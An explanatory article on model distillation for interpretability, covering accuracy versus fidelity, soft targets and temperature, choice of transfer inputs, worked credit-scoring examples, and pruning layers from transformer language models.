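# Model distillation for interpretability: fitting a simple student model to a neural network's predictions

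## What model distillation is and how it came to be used for explanation

In machine learning, model distillation means training a simple model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one, called the teacher. When the aim is interpretability, or finding out how a model arrives at its outputs, the teacher is usually a neural network too large for anyone to follow, and the student is a model a person can read in full, such as a short decision tree. People then study the student to learn about the teacher.

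Engineers usually train the teacher on examples with known answers, called true labels, such as a doctor's diagnosis of an X-ray image. They train the student on the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones, because a student that corrected the teacher's mistakes would misrepresent how the teacher behaves.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of inputs, called the transfer set. These inputs need no true labels.
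2. Run the teacher on each input and record its output.
3. Fit the student to the recorded pairs of input and output.
4. Run teacher and student on fresh inputs and compare their answers.

Two percentages, accuracy and fidelity, are easy to confuse at the last step. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik defined accuracy as the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the share on which the student agrees with the network. Suppose the network is right on 90 of 100 test images and the student gives the same answer as the network on all 100. The student's fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 90%.

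Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives the same idea a mathematical form. Let f be the teacher, g the student and D the distribution from which the inputs come. The student's error is

error(g) = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

and fidelity is one minus this error. No true label appears in the formula. D does appear, so a fidelity figure holds for one kind of input and may well drop on another.

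### Neural networks and decision trees

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. The last layer gives every possible answer a score, and the network turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the network assigns high probabilities to the true labels.

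This arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used as one of their teachers a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has two layers of 1,200 neurons each between input and output, and about 2.4 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Anyone with the file can look up any weight, but almost none of the weights means anything on its own.

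The language models behind chatbots are transformers, which have more elaborate layers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer, also called a block, updates these lists in two stages. First, attention adds to each token's list a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, using weights the model computes anew for every text. Then a small feedforward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's list separately. The units inside it, called MLP neurons, each output one activation per token. Large models stack dozens of these blocks, and after the last one the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

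A decision tree is much simpler. It reaches an answer by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Suppose that a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and that someone distills the network into a tree with three tests:

- Is the applicant's income under 30,000?
  - If yes: are the applicant's savings over 10,000? Approve if they are, refuse if they are not.
  - If no: has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? Refuse if so, approve if not.

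The tree's end points, which hold its answers, are called leaves, and this tree has four. Every applicant goes through two tests and reaches one leaf. An applicant with an income of 25,000 and savings of 4,000 is refused, and the tree shows that larger savings would have led to approval. The tree does not use the applicant's postcode, but this is evidence about whether the network uses the postcode only to the extent that the tree follows the network closely.

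Not every tree is this easy to read. In *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, an overview for general readers in The Gradient, Owen Shen repeats the point that a tree with a billion nodes may still be hard to understand. Readability also depends on what the tests measure. Shen trained two trees, each three tests deep, on images of handwritten digits. The first used named features, such as the digit's width and the number of corners in its outline. It classified narrow digits as ones, which makes sense, and got 33% of the training images right. The second used the brightness of single pixels and got 50% right, but Shen could not tell why those pixels had become the splitting points.

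Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that a single decision tree is rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, even when an exact algorithm has found the best possible tree. If a small tree predicted as well as the network, one could use the tree directly and would not need a teacher network or an explanation of it.

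### From rule extraction to distillation and back

Researchers were extracting readable rules from neural networks by the late 1980s. Craven and Shavlik cite work from 1988 onward, beginning with a system for medical diagnosis. Many of the early methods worked only on networks with a particular design or training method. Others took ordinary networks but assumed that each hidden neuron behaves roughly like an on-off switch. In Craven and Shavlik's experience, these methods produced sets of rules far too complex to follow.

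Their own algorithm, Trepan, dates from the mid-1990s and needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to run the network on chosen inputs without looking inside it. Trepan builds a tree from the network's answers, and in their experiments they capped the tree at 15 tests. They described the task as producing a description that people can understand but that "classifies instances in the same way as the network". This is distillation for explanation, although the term "distillation" came about twenty years later.

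The statisticians Breiman and Shang did something similar in 1996 with a different kind of teacher, an ensemble of decision trees whose combined predictions are more accurate than any one tree's. They used the ensemble to create a data set, then fitted a single tree to it. They called the result a born-again tree, and it was nearly as accurate as the ensemble. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-again Tree Ensembles*, credit Breiman and Shang as the first to replace such an ensemble with a newly built, simpler classifier.

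The procedure then reappeared as a way to make models smaller and faster, which had little to do with interpretability. The best models of the early 2000s were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) pointed out in *Model compression* that these took too much storage and computing time for a search engine or a hearing aid, so they trained a small, fast model on the ensemble's predictions. Ba and Caruana later reported in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small neural networks from that work had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana used the same method to train shallow networks to imitate deep ones.

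Hinton and colleagues named the procedure distillation in 2015. Their aim was also practical. They argued that training can be slow, but a model that serves many users has to run quickly and use little computation, so it makes sense to train one large model and then transfer what it has learned to a small one. Their main technical change was to train the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, softened so that unlikely answers still affect its training.

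Model distillation has no single agreed name. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) groups together work on knowledge distillation, model compression, compact approximations, mimicking models and teacher-student models, which are all much the same idea. Interpretability researchers also call the procedure model simplification and the student a global surrogate.

Around 2017, more researchers began using distillation for explanation again. That year, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton distilled a neural network into a soft decision tree, in which each test is a learned weighted sum that gives a probability of going each way. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) reviewed the history of compression and said they would use the technique "for another purpose: interpretation", with ordinary decision trees as students.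 Of the nine works on decision trees in Boix-Adserà's survey of distillation for interpretability, three date from the 1990s, three from 2017 and three from the years between, so the older line of work had thinned out but never stopped.

### Compression and explanation

Compression and explanation use the same four steps, so people can easily mistake success at one for success at the other. In compression, the student replaces the teacher. In distillation for explanation, the teacher normally stays in service and the student serves as a description of it. A student that corrects one of the teacher's errors is therefore a better replacement, but it describes the teacher falsely on that input.

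In an experiment on digit recognition, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, with two layers of 800 neurons, made 146 errors when they trained it on the true labels alone, but only 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's probabilities. This is a very good result for compression, because the added training closed nearly all of the gap between the two networks.

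The result is much less useful as an explanation. The student still has about 1.3 million weights, so it is hardly easier to interpret than the teacher. We also can't tell from the error counts how often the two networks agree. If the student's 74 errors include all 67 of the teacher's, the two might differ on as few as 7 images. If the errors don't overlap at all, they differ on 141. This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good digit reader, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which digits the teacher misreads, because if there is no overlap, the student reads all of those correctly.

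Hinton and colleagues also found that giving the true labels a small weight in the student's training helps. A small model usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and they write that "erring in the direction of the correct answer turns out to be helpful". This is sound advice for compression, but when the student is meant to explain the teacher, the true labels pull it away from the teacher's predictions in the cases where the teacher is wrong, which are often the cases people most want explained.

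When the purpose of distillation is explanation, fidelity matters more than accuracy, and Craven and Shavlik's results show how far the two can differ. On the voting records of members of Congress, their tree had an accuracy of 90.8% and a fidelity of 95.9%. On a task of recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6% and 85.7%. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, one of them must be right. The networks' own accuracies were 92.2% on the voting records and 90.6% on the promoters, which implies that the tree repeated about five in six of the network's mistakes on the first task but only about two in five on the second. Anyone using the promoter tree to find the network's mistakes would have missed most of them, even though the tree was more accurate than those Craven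 and Shavlik grew from the true labels.

Fidelity alone is not enough either, because a perfect copy of the network would have a fidelity of 100% and explain nothing. The student also has to be small enough to read, and making it smaller tends to lower its fidelity. Craven and Shavlik remark that in some domains only a very large tree will describe a network to a high level of fidelity, so they included a size limit. Vidal and colleagues worked out the worst case for a single tree that must agree with an ensemble of trees on every possible input. It has to be as deep as all the trees in the ensemble put together, so ten trees of depth three could require one of depth thirty. Such cases are mostly contrived, and the trees in their experiments were generally shallower. For neural networks, which are less regular than tree ensembles, they found only approximate methods in the literature.

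Authors do not always distinguish a student's accuracy from its resemblance to the network. Liu and colleagues set out to interpret deep networks, but the result they emphasize is that their distilled trees are about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained in the usual way. This is useful to someone who wants a readable tree to use in its own right, for whom its resemblance to the network hardly matters, but it is weak evidence about the network. Vidal and Ferry make the distinction clearer in their survey, which treats model compression and global surrogate explanations as separate tasks.

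Projects also differ in how much of the teacher they simplify. Some remove whole layers and briefly retrain the rest, which leaves a shorter network of the same kind. Some fit decision trees to parts of the network, such as single MLP neurons, and leave the rest unchanged. Others replace the whole network with a single simple model, as Craven and Shavlik did, so the student has to reproduce the network's whole mapping from input to output.

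## Choosing the student, its targets and its inputs

### Leaving out the true labels

Suppose a bank made 1,000 loans before it had a neural network, so it knows which borrowers repaid. It now runs its network on the old applications. Of the 750 borrowers with incomes above 30,000, 675 repaid. Of the 250 with lower incomes, 50 did. One district was home to 150 of the higher-income borrowers and 50 of the lower-income ones, and both groups repaid at the same rates as borrowers with similar incomes elsewhere. The network rejects every lower-income applicant and everyone from the district, including 135 higher-income people who repaid.

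If an analyst fits a decision tree to the repayment records, the tree tests only income, because district makes no difference to repayment. This tree is right about 875 of the 1,000 borrowers, but anyone who took it for a description of the network would conclude that the network uses only income. If the analyst fits the tree to the network's decisions instead, it adds a second test, which approves applicants with incomes above 30,000 unless they live in the district. The new tree agrees with the network on all 1,000 applications. It predicts repayment less accurately, getting 755 right, because it repeats the network's error.

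The repayment records can still be used to fit a second model to compare with the student. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) did this with risk scores used by police forces, courts and lenders in *Distill-and-Compare*. They fitted one model to the scores and another of the same kind to the real outcomes, then looked for differences. They first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One of these scores estimates the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, giving three points for one circumstance and one point for each of two others. The student recovered these weights and gave the remaining features zero.

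Tan and colleagues' test on a Chicago police score is closer to the credit example. The score estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, and the police said it used 8 of the 16 features in the published data. The student was given all 16 and assigned no importance to the 8 unused ones, which included race and sex. The model fitted to real outcomes did use them. Someone who fitted only that model could have accused the police of scoring people by race, even though race was not an input to the score.

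### Hard targets, soft targets and logits

A student can be trained on hard or soft targets, which record the teacher's predictions in less or more detail. A hard target records only the teacher's top answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network classifies a picture as a dog. The hard target is 1 for dog and 0 for cow, cat and car. The soft target is 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car, so it also records that the network detects some resemblance to a cat and almost none to a car.

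The network computes these probabilities from its logits with a formula called the softmax. Hinton and colleagues added a number T, the temperature, which is normally 1:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for answer i, q_i is its probability, and the sum is over all answers. For three answers with logits 4, 2 and 0, the calculation is as follows.

| Logit z | exp(z) | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z/4) | Probability at T = 4 |
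|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.60 | 0.87 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.12 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The order of the answers stays the same at any temperature, so the hard target does too. But the first answer is about 55 times as probable as the last at temperature 1, and less than three times as probable at temperature 4.

A student network usually learns from the teacher's probabilities by minimizing the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, where p_i is the teacher's probability for an answer and q_i is the student's. Each answer is weighted by the teacher's probability, so an answer with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect. Yet a good teacher's small probabilities contain much of the interesting information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, one handwritten 2 has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while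 for another 2 the reverse is true. Using a higher temperature for both teacher and student during training makes such differences large enough to learn from.

Another option is to skip the probabilities and fit the student to the logits by regression, minimizing the squared difference. Hinton and colleagues showed that this is what their method turns into at very high temperatures. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust the student's logit z_i, is (q_i − p_i)/T. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the logits for each input average zero, the gradient is then approximately

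(z_i − v_i) / (N T²),

where v_i is the teacher's logit and N the number of answers. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits.

Regression on logits therefore gives every answer equal weight, including answers to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The teacher's own training barely constrains the logits of those answers, so they may be mostly noise. A student with plenty of capacity can fit them and still fit the other logits well. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well when the student had at least 300 neurons in each of its two layers. With only 30 per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that ignoring the least likely answers helps a very small student.

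Soft targets also reduce the number of examples a student needs. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recognition network that classified 58.9% of short test segments correctly. The same design trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% with true labels and 57.0% with soft targets from the first network, which was trained on all the data. Soft targets can even carry information about answers missing from the transfer set. When the researchers removed every 3 from the transfer set for digits, hard targets would have given the student no example of that answer. With soft targets, the student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after the researchers raised its general tendency to answer "3".

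These students were neural networks. A decision tree has no logits of its own, so Liu and colleagues treated the problem as regression. Each leaf of their tree stores the teacher's average logits for the training examples that reach it, and the algorithm picks the tests that minimize the squared differences within each branch. A softmax then turns the leaf's averages into probabilities.

The benefit for trees is less certain. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022) compared six ways of using a teacher's outputs to train decision trees. The best gained about two or three points over ordinary trees on income data and Connect-4 positions, but made hardly any difference on handwritten digits. These gains are all in predicting the true labels, so they don't show which targets produce the most faithful tree.

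For explanation, the right target depends on what the reader wants to know. If a network approves one applicant with a probability of 0.51 and another with 0.99, the hard targets are identical, and a tree fitted to them cannot show that the first was a close call. But a tree fitted to logits may use some of its few tests on differences in confidence that never change a decision, so hard targets may be better for someone who only wants to know whom the network refuses.

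### Mixing the true labels back in

Many distillation methods use both kinds of information. Hinton and colleagues, who gave the labels a small weight, minimized a weighted average of two cross-entropies, one with the teacher's soft targets and one with the true labels. Frosst and Hinton also mixed true labels into the targets for their soft decision tree. Biehler and colleagues tested a version that works with any student, in which the new target is

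α × (true label) + (1 − α) × (teacher's probability).

They say the purpose is to keep more of the original information and possibly correct the teacher's mistakes. They also tested probability shift, which swaps the probability of the teacher's answer with that of the correct one wherever the teacher is wrong. This method gave the best predictions of income at six of the nine tree depths they tried.

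In the credit example, these corrections would remove what the analyst is looking for. Suppose the network gives each of the 150 better-paid applicants from the district a 30% chance of repaying, but 90% of them repaid. A leaf containing all 150 has an average target of 0.9α + 0.3(1 − α), or 0.3 + 0.6α. Once α is above one third, this exceeds 0.5, and the tree approves the whole group. With α at 0.2, the tree still refuses them, but the average target of 0.42 makes the refusal look much closer to an approval than it was. Probability shift would turn the target into an approval for all 135 who repaid, and the tree would probably no longer include the district test.

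The damage is hard to notice afterwards because the corrected tree predicts repayment better than the faithful one. To measure fidelity in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the true labels zero weight in their main experiments so that the labels could not confound the results. The same choice makes sense for anyone who wants to explain a teacher.

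### Where the inputs come from

True labels are often slow or expensive to get. A bank has to wait to see whether a loan is repaid, and a hospital has to pay a doctor to read an X-ray. Getting a target from the teacher takes one run of the network. The input can be real or invented, as long as it is in the right format, and the teacher's output is always the correct target because the student's task is to reproduce it. Someone who can run the teacher freely can therefore make as many training examples as their inputs and computing time allow.

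The easiest inputs to use are the ones the teacher was trained on. Hinton and colleagues found that these work well, but they are less useful for explanation because the teacher usually makes fewer mistakes on them than on new inputs, since training pushed its outputs toward the true labels. Stanton and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Students trained on the teacher's own images were more accurate than students trained on images set aside for distillation, but they agreed with the teacher less. Using both sets gave the best results.

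Unlabeled data can help a great deal. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit-reading network on only 200 images, which made it about 85% accurate. They then distilled it into another network with the same architecture, using 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test set, so it must have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

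More inputs are not always enough. For photographs, Stanton and colleagues had no more real images from the same source, so they added images made by a generative network. Agreement improved only modestly and stayed far below 99%, even though the teacher and student again had the same design. Tan and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They added 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes, and the student's typical error on the ten-point scale fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. They concluded that the data probably lacked information that COMPAS uses, which adding more people could not supply. They could not run COMPAS on people they chose, so their transfer set was limited to the scores the county had released.

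The amount of added data that works best for prediction may be wrong for explaining the network. Biehler and colleagues trained a network to predict how long a computing task takes, then used it to label extra examples for a tree of depth seven. The tree's squared error against the true times fell from 24.7 with no extra examples to 10.3 with about 12,000, then rose to 11.4 with about 24,000. That rise is a reason to stop near 12,000 if the goal is good predictions, but not if the goal is to describe the network, because every added example correctly records what the network does.

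Generated inputs can also be unrealistic. Drawing each field of a loan application separately, for example, will produce some impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The network still returns a probability for them, but its training did nothing to keep that probability sensible. The student fits it anyway, and a small tree may use a split on impossible applicants, leaving one fewer for real ones. The fidelity figure is also misleading if the test inputs include many such cases.

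One remedy is to make small changes to real examples, as Breiman and Shang did for their born-again trees. Another, which Vidal and Ferry describe, is to require the student to agree with the teacher only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions where real data are dense enough. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) give similar advice for local surrogates, which are students fitted to the teacher's behavior around a single input. These are most reliable when the altered inputs stay close to real data, and anyone who publishes one should state how they generated the inputs. However, a transfer set that stays close to ordinary data may lack rare inputs on which the network behaves differently.

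Realistic inputs can also be unlike anything in the teacher's training data. Biehler and colleagues trained a network on about 670,000 defaulted bank contracts to predict how much of the money the bank would lose. They then used it to label contracts from customers who had never defaulted with the loss predicted if they did, and added some of these to the training data for their trees. The resulting trees made more close estimates than ordinary trees, but also slightly more large errors.

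It also helps to choose inputs for the parts of the student that have too few examples. Each test in a tree splits the data between two branches, so fewer examples reach the nodes near the leaves. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so 1,000 applications would average about eight per leaf. There is little one can do about this with true labels, but with a teacher one can generate more applications that satisfy every test leading to a branch with few examples, then label them by running the network. The sampling algorithm of Bastani and colleagues is based on this idea.

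### What a reader can follow

Vidal and Ferry note that researchers have no general agreement on what makes a model interpretable, although most accept linear models, additive models, rule lists and decision trees if they are small. These models are easy to read in different ways.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. The reader looks at only one number per feature, but the model can't represent that extra income matters a lot up to 30,000 and hardly at all after that. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the reader looks at one graph per feature. It still can't represent that living in a certain district counts against young applicants more than old ones. Adding terms for pairs of features solves this but gives the reader more graphs to look at.

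A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one whose condition holds gives the answer. Short lists are easy to follow. In a long one, the tenth rule applies only to cases that matched none of the first nine, so the reader has to keep all of them in mind. In a tree, each case follows a single path, and the effect of one feature can depend on another. But a tree can only approximate a gradual effect in steps, through a series of separate tests. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that both linear models and ordinary trees became much less faithful as the teacher gained layers, even though they had to match it only near one input. The paper attributes the trees' difficulty to their rigid splits on single features.

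Tan and colleagues needed a student they could compare with a model of real outcomes. With additive models, one can subtract the curves feature by feature. It isn't obvious how to subtract one tree from another, because the two may use different tests in a different order. Tan and colleagues also fitted linear models and random forests, which are large ensembles of trees, too complex to read. The figures below are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical gap between the student's score and the real one.

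| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club loans (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

The random forest serves as a check on the readable students. For the loans, curves are clearly better than straight lines, and the forest does hardly any better than the additive model with pairs, so a simpler student probably loses little accuracy. For the Chicago score, the forest is noticeably closer than the additive models, which suggests that the score contains patterns they miss. On COMPAS, every student does about equally badly. This may be because the data lack something the score depends on, and it weakens any conclusions drawn from the COMPAS student. Tan and colleagues found that this student assigned African American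 defendants more risk than the recorded outcomes warranted, but it was typically off by two points on a ten-point scale.

### Trading fidelity for size

The choice of size can be written as a formula. In the general form that Vidal and Ferry give, one picks the student g that minimizes

L(g, f) + λR(g),

where f is the teacher, L measures how far the student departs from it, R measures the student's size, and λ is the penalty weight. R might count the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list or the features in a linear model. A larger λ favors a smaller student.

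For the bank's network, let L be the share of the 1,000 applications on which the tree and the network disagree, and let R be the number of leaves in the tree. The network approves 600 applicants and refuses 400, so a one-leaf tree that approves everyone disagrees with it on 40%. The tree that tests only income disagrees on the 150 better-paid applicants from the district, and the tree that also tests district never disagrees. The last three columns give the total, L + λR, for three values of the penalty weight λ.

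| Tree | Leaves | Disagreement | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Test income | 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Test income and district | 3 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The full tree has the lowest total when λ is 0.05. At 0.2 the lowest total comes from the tree that tests only income, and at 0.3 from the tree that approves everyone. The result at 0.2 is the most troubling, because the analyst got the same tree from the repayment records. Its 85% fidelity sounds respectable, but it doesn't show how the network treats the district.

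In this setup, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes disagreement on more than a share λ of the transfer set. Even with λ at 0.01, a rule that affects fewer than 10 of the 1,000 applicants would not appear in the tree. The choice of inputs therefore affects the choice of tree. If the analyst duplicates each of the 200 applications from the district, the income tree disagrees with the network on 300 of 1,200 applications, or 25%, and the district test returns to the tree even with λ at 0.2. Someone who suspects that a network treats a small group differently can add more inputs from that group, as long as they also report fidelity on the original mix.

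Many researchers limit the student's size instead of penalizing it. Liu and colleagues stopped at a depth of 10 because they considered deeper trees extremely hard to understand. Their tree for recognizing digits classified 86.6% of test images correctly and the network 99.3%, so the two disagreed on at least 12.7% of the images. Without the depth limit, the tree's accuracy rose only to 88.3%. It still disagreed with the network on at least 11% of the images, so most of the gap was evidently not due to the limit.

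Part of a tree's mismatch with its teacher can also come from how it was grown. The usual algorithms are greedy, choosing the test that looks best at each point and never reconsidering it. Vidal and Ferry survey exact methods that search for the best tree of a given size, and several studies found that these trees predict a few percentage points more accurately than greedy ones. Vidal and Ferry point out that the same methods could fit students if the teacher's outputs replaced the true labels. This would help show whether a poor match arises because no small tree can describe the network or because the algorithm chose a bad tree, although exact methods become slow on large problems.

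## Removing layers from the network

The most direct way to make a smaller student is to remove some of the teacher's layers. Engineers call this depth pruning and use it mainly to make language models faster. The student starts with most of the teacher's weights, whereas a decision tree has to learn everything from the transfer set. Removing layers is also a form of ablation, in which researchers switch off a component to see what changes. If a network still adds correctly without its twentieth layer, that layer wasn't necessary for addition.

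### Why the network still runs

Each layer of a transformer adds something to every token's list of numbers. If x_ℓ is the list that enters layer ℓ and f_ℓ is the layer's calculation, then

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ).

After L layers, numbered from 0, the list is a running sum of the starting list and all the layers' contributions:

x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_(L−1)(x_(L−1)).

Deleting layer 10 removes one term from this sum. Layer 11 then receives x_10 instead of x_11. Both lists have the same number of entries, so the calculation still works. The later terms change, because each layer computes its term from the list it receives. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, therefore expected little damage from deleting a layer that adds little. They also expected more damage from deleting an early layer than a late one,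 because more of the network depends on an early layer's output.

The running sum seems to make deletion possible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which image networks kept working after losing a layer only if they had a running sum. The same paper repeats the test on transformers, using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighboring ones, and their models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

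### Choosing which layers to remove

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Score each layer, or each run of neighboring layers, by how much the network seems to need it.
2. Delete the layers with the lowest scores and connect the layers on either side of the gap.
3. Repair the damage if necessary, often with a short round of training called healing.

Gromov and colleagues score a run of n layers by the angle between the list that enters the run and the list that leaves it:

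d = (1/π) arccos( x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+n) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_(ℓ+n)‖) ).

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. ‖x‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They use the list for the last token of each text, the only one that depends on the whole text, and combine the results over many texts. A score of 0 means the list still points in the same direction, 0.5 means it has turned by a right angle, and 1 means it has reversed.

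Suppose the lists have only two entries, and one layer receives (4, 3) and passes on (3, 4). The products add up to 24 and both lists have length 5, so the fraction is 24/25, or 0.96. The angle is about 16.3 degrees out of a possible 180, which gives a score of 0.09. The next layer receives (3, 4) and passes on (3, 4.2). The angle is only 1.3 degrees and the score is 0.007, so the method deletes this layer first.

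That could be a serious mistake. If a later neuron activates only when the second entry is above 4.1, and the network's answer depends on that neuron, the change from 4 to 4.2 decides the answer. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative of the angular score, one minus the cosine of the angle. It proves that, for any set of distinct questions, it is possible to build a transformer that answers all of them correctly but gets all of them wrong after losing the layer with the lowest score. In OLMo, a real language model, layer 16 has a very low cosine score, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten data sets.

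Hinostroza and colleagues propose deleting each layer in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy directly. Their score is

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full network − chance),

where chance is the accuracy expected from guessing, and any difference below zero counts as zero. If a network gets 65% on a test with four options per question and 45% without a certain layer, the layer's score is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. Across three models and ten data sets, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was moderate at best (−0.46 for Pythia) and sometimes very weak (−0.15 for OLMo). The cosine score is much cheaper, however. Choosing a quarter of the layers in LLaMA-3-8B took under 9 minutes on average with cosine and 4.6 hours with accuracy.

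Accuracy is a better guide to what a layer does, but it is measured against true labels, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the teacher. Removing layer 23 of the Mistral model raised its accuracy on a set of math problems by about 25%. The accuracy score therefore rates this layer as harmful, but the network evidently behaves quite differently from the teacher without it. Other scores compare the network's output probabilities with and without the layer, which is closer to measuring fidelity. Students chosen using these scores were less accurate in Hinostroza and colleagues' tests, which is hardly surprising, since the accuracy score selects for accuracy. This result doesn't show which students were more faithful.

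Even when a test measures the network's outputs, the result can depend on how one disables the layer. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares output probabilities after overwriting one layer's weights with another's, and treats this as a separate test from skipping the layer. Two layers might be interchangeable even if the network needs both.

### Repairing the gap

There are three common repairs, and only one of them is distillation.

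Gromov and colleagues continued training the shortened network on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. The network kept the teacher's remaining weights, but it was trained on the words people had written, which served as true labels, and not on the teacher's predictions. Gromov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a penalty when the network's activations at the point of the cut differ from the teacher's.

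The second repair trains the shortened network on the intact network's outputs, which makes it a student in the full sense. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes cutting Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16 and training the result to match the original's soft targets, without the usual text-prediction loss. The training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. This differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing either one trains the student in the same way. The compressed Polish model in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) was also trained on soft targets.

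Some methods also match the network's internal activations. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends this when removing many layers, and matching only the output probabilities when removing few. *Six Layers Less* (2026) removes 6 of the 32 encoder layers in Whisper, a speech recognition system, and trains the rest to reproduce the full encoder's activations, without using transcripts.

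One form of distillation that takes less computation has the teacher write answers to a set of prompts, then trains the student on them as ordinary text. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and compared this method with training on the answers supplied with the prompts. With the teacher's answers, the shortened model kept 91.4% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, about 26 percentage points more than with the supplied answers.

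The third repair requires no training. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces the missing layers with a single linear map, a grid of fixed weights that approximates their combined effect. The method splits the list of numbers leaving the last layer before the gap into m, the part that layer's MLP added, and y, the rest. It then finds the map T that brings y + mT as close as possible to the deleted layers' original output.

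If each list held a single number, T would be a single number too. Suppose that for one token y is 2, m is 1 and the target is 5. T would have to be 3, because 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. For another token y is 4, m is 2 and the target is 9, so T would have to be 2.5. The least-squares compromise is 2.6, which produces 4.6 and 9.2. In a real model T has millions of entries, but it can be merged into the weights of the MLP before the gap, so the network gets no larger. This is a patch rather than distillation, because T is fitted to the teacher's activations and the student never learns from the teacher's answers.

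### Results on multiple-choice tests

Gromov and colleagues tried their method on seven language models with 32 to 80 layers. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a test with four options per question. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing helped only modestly on this test.

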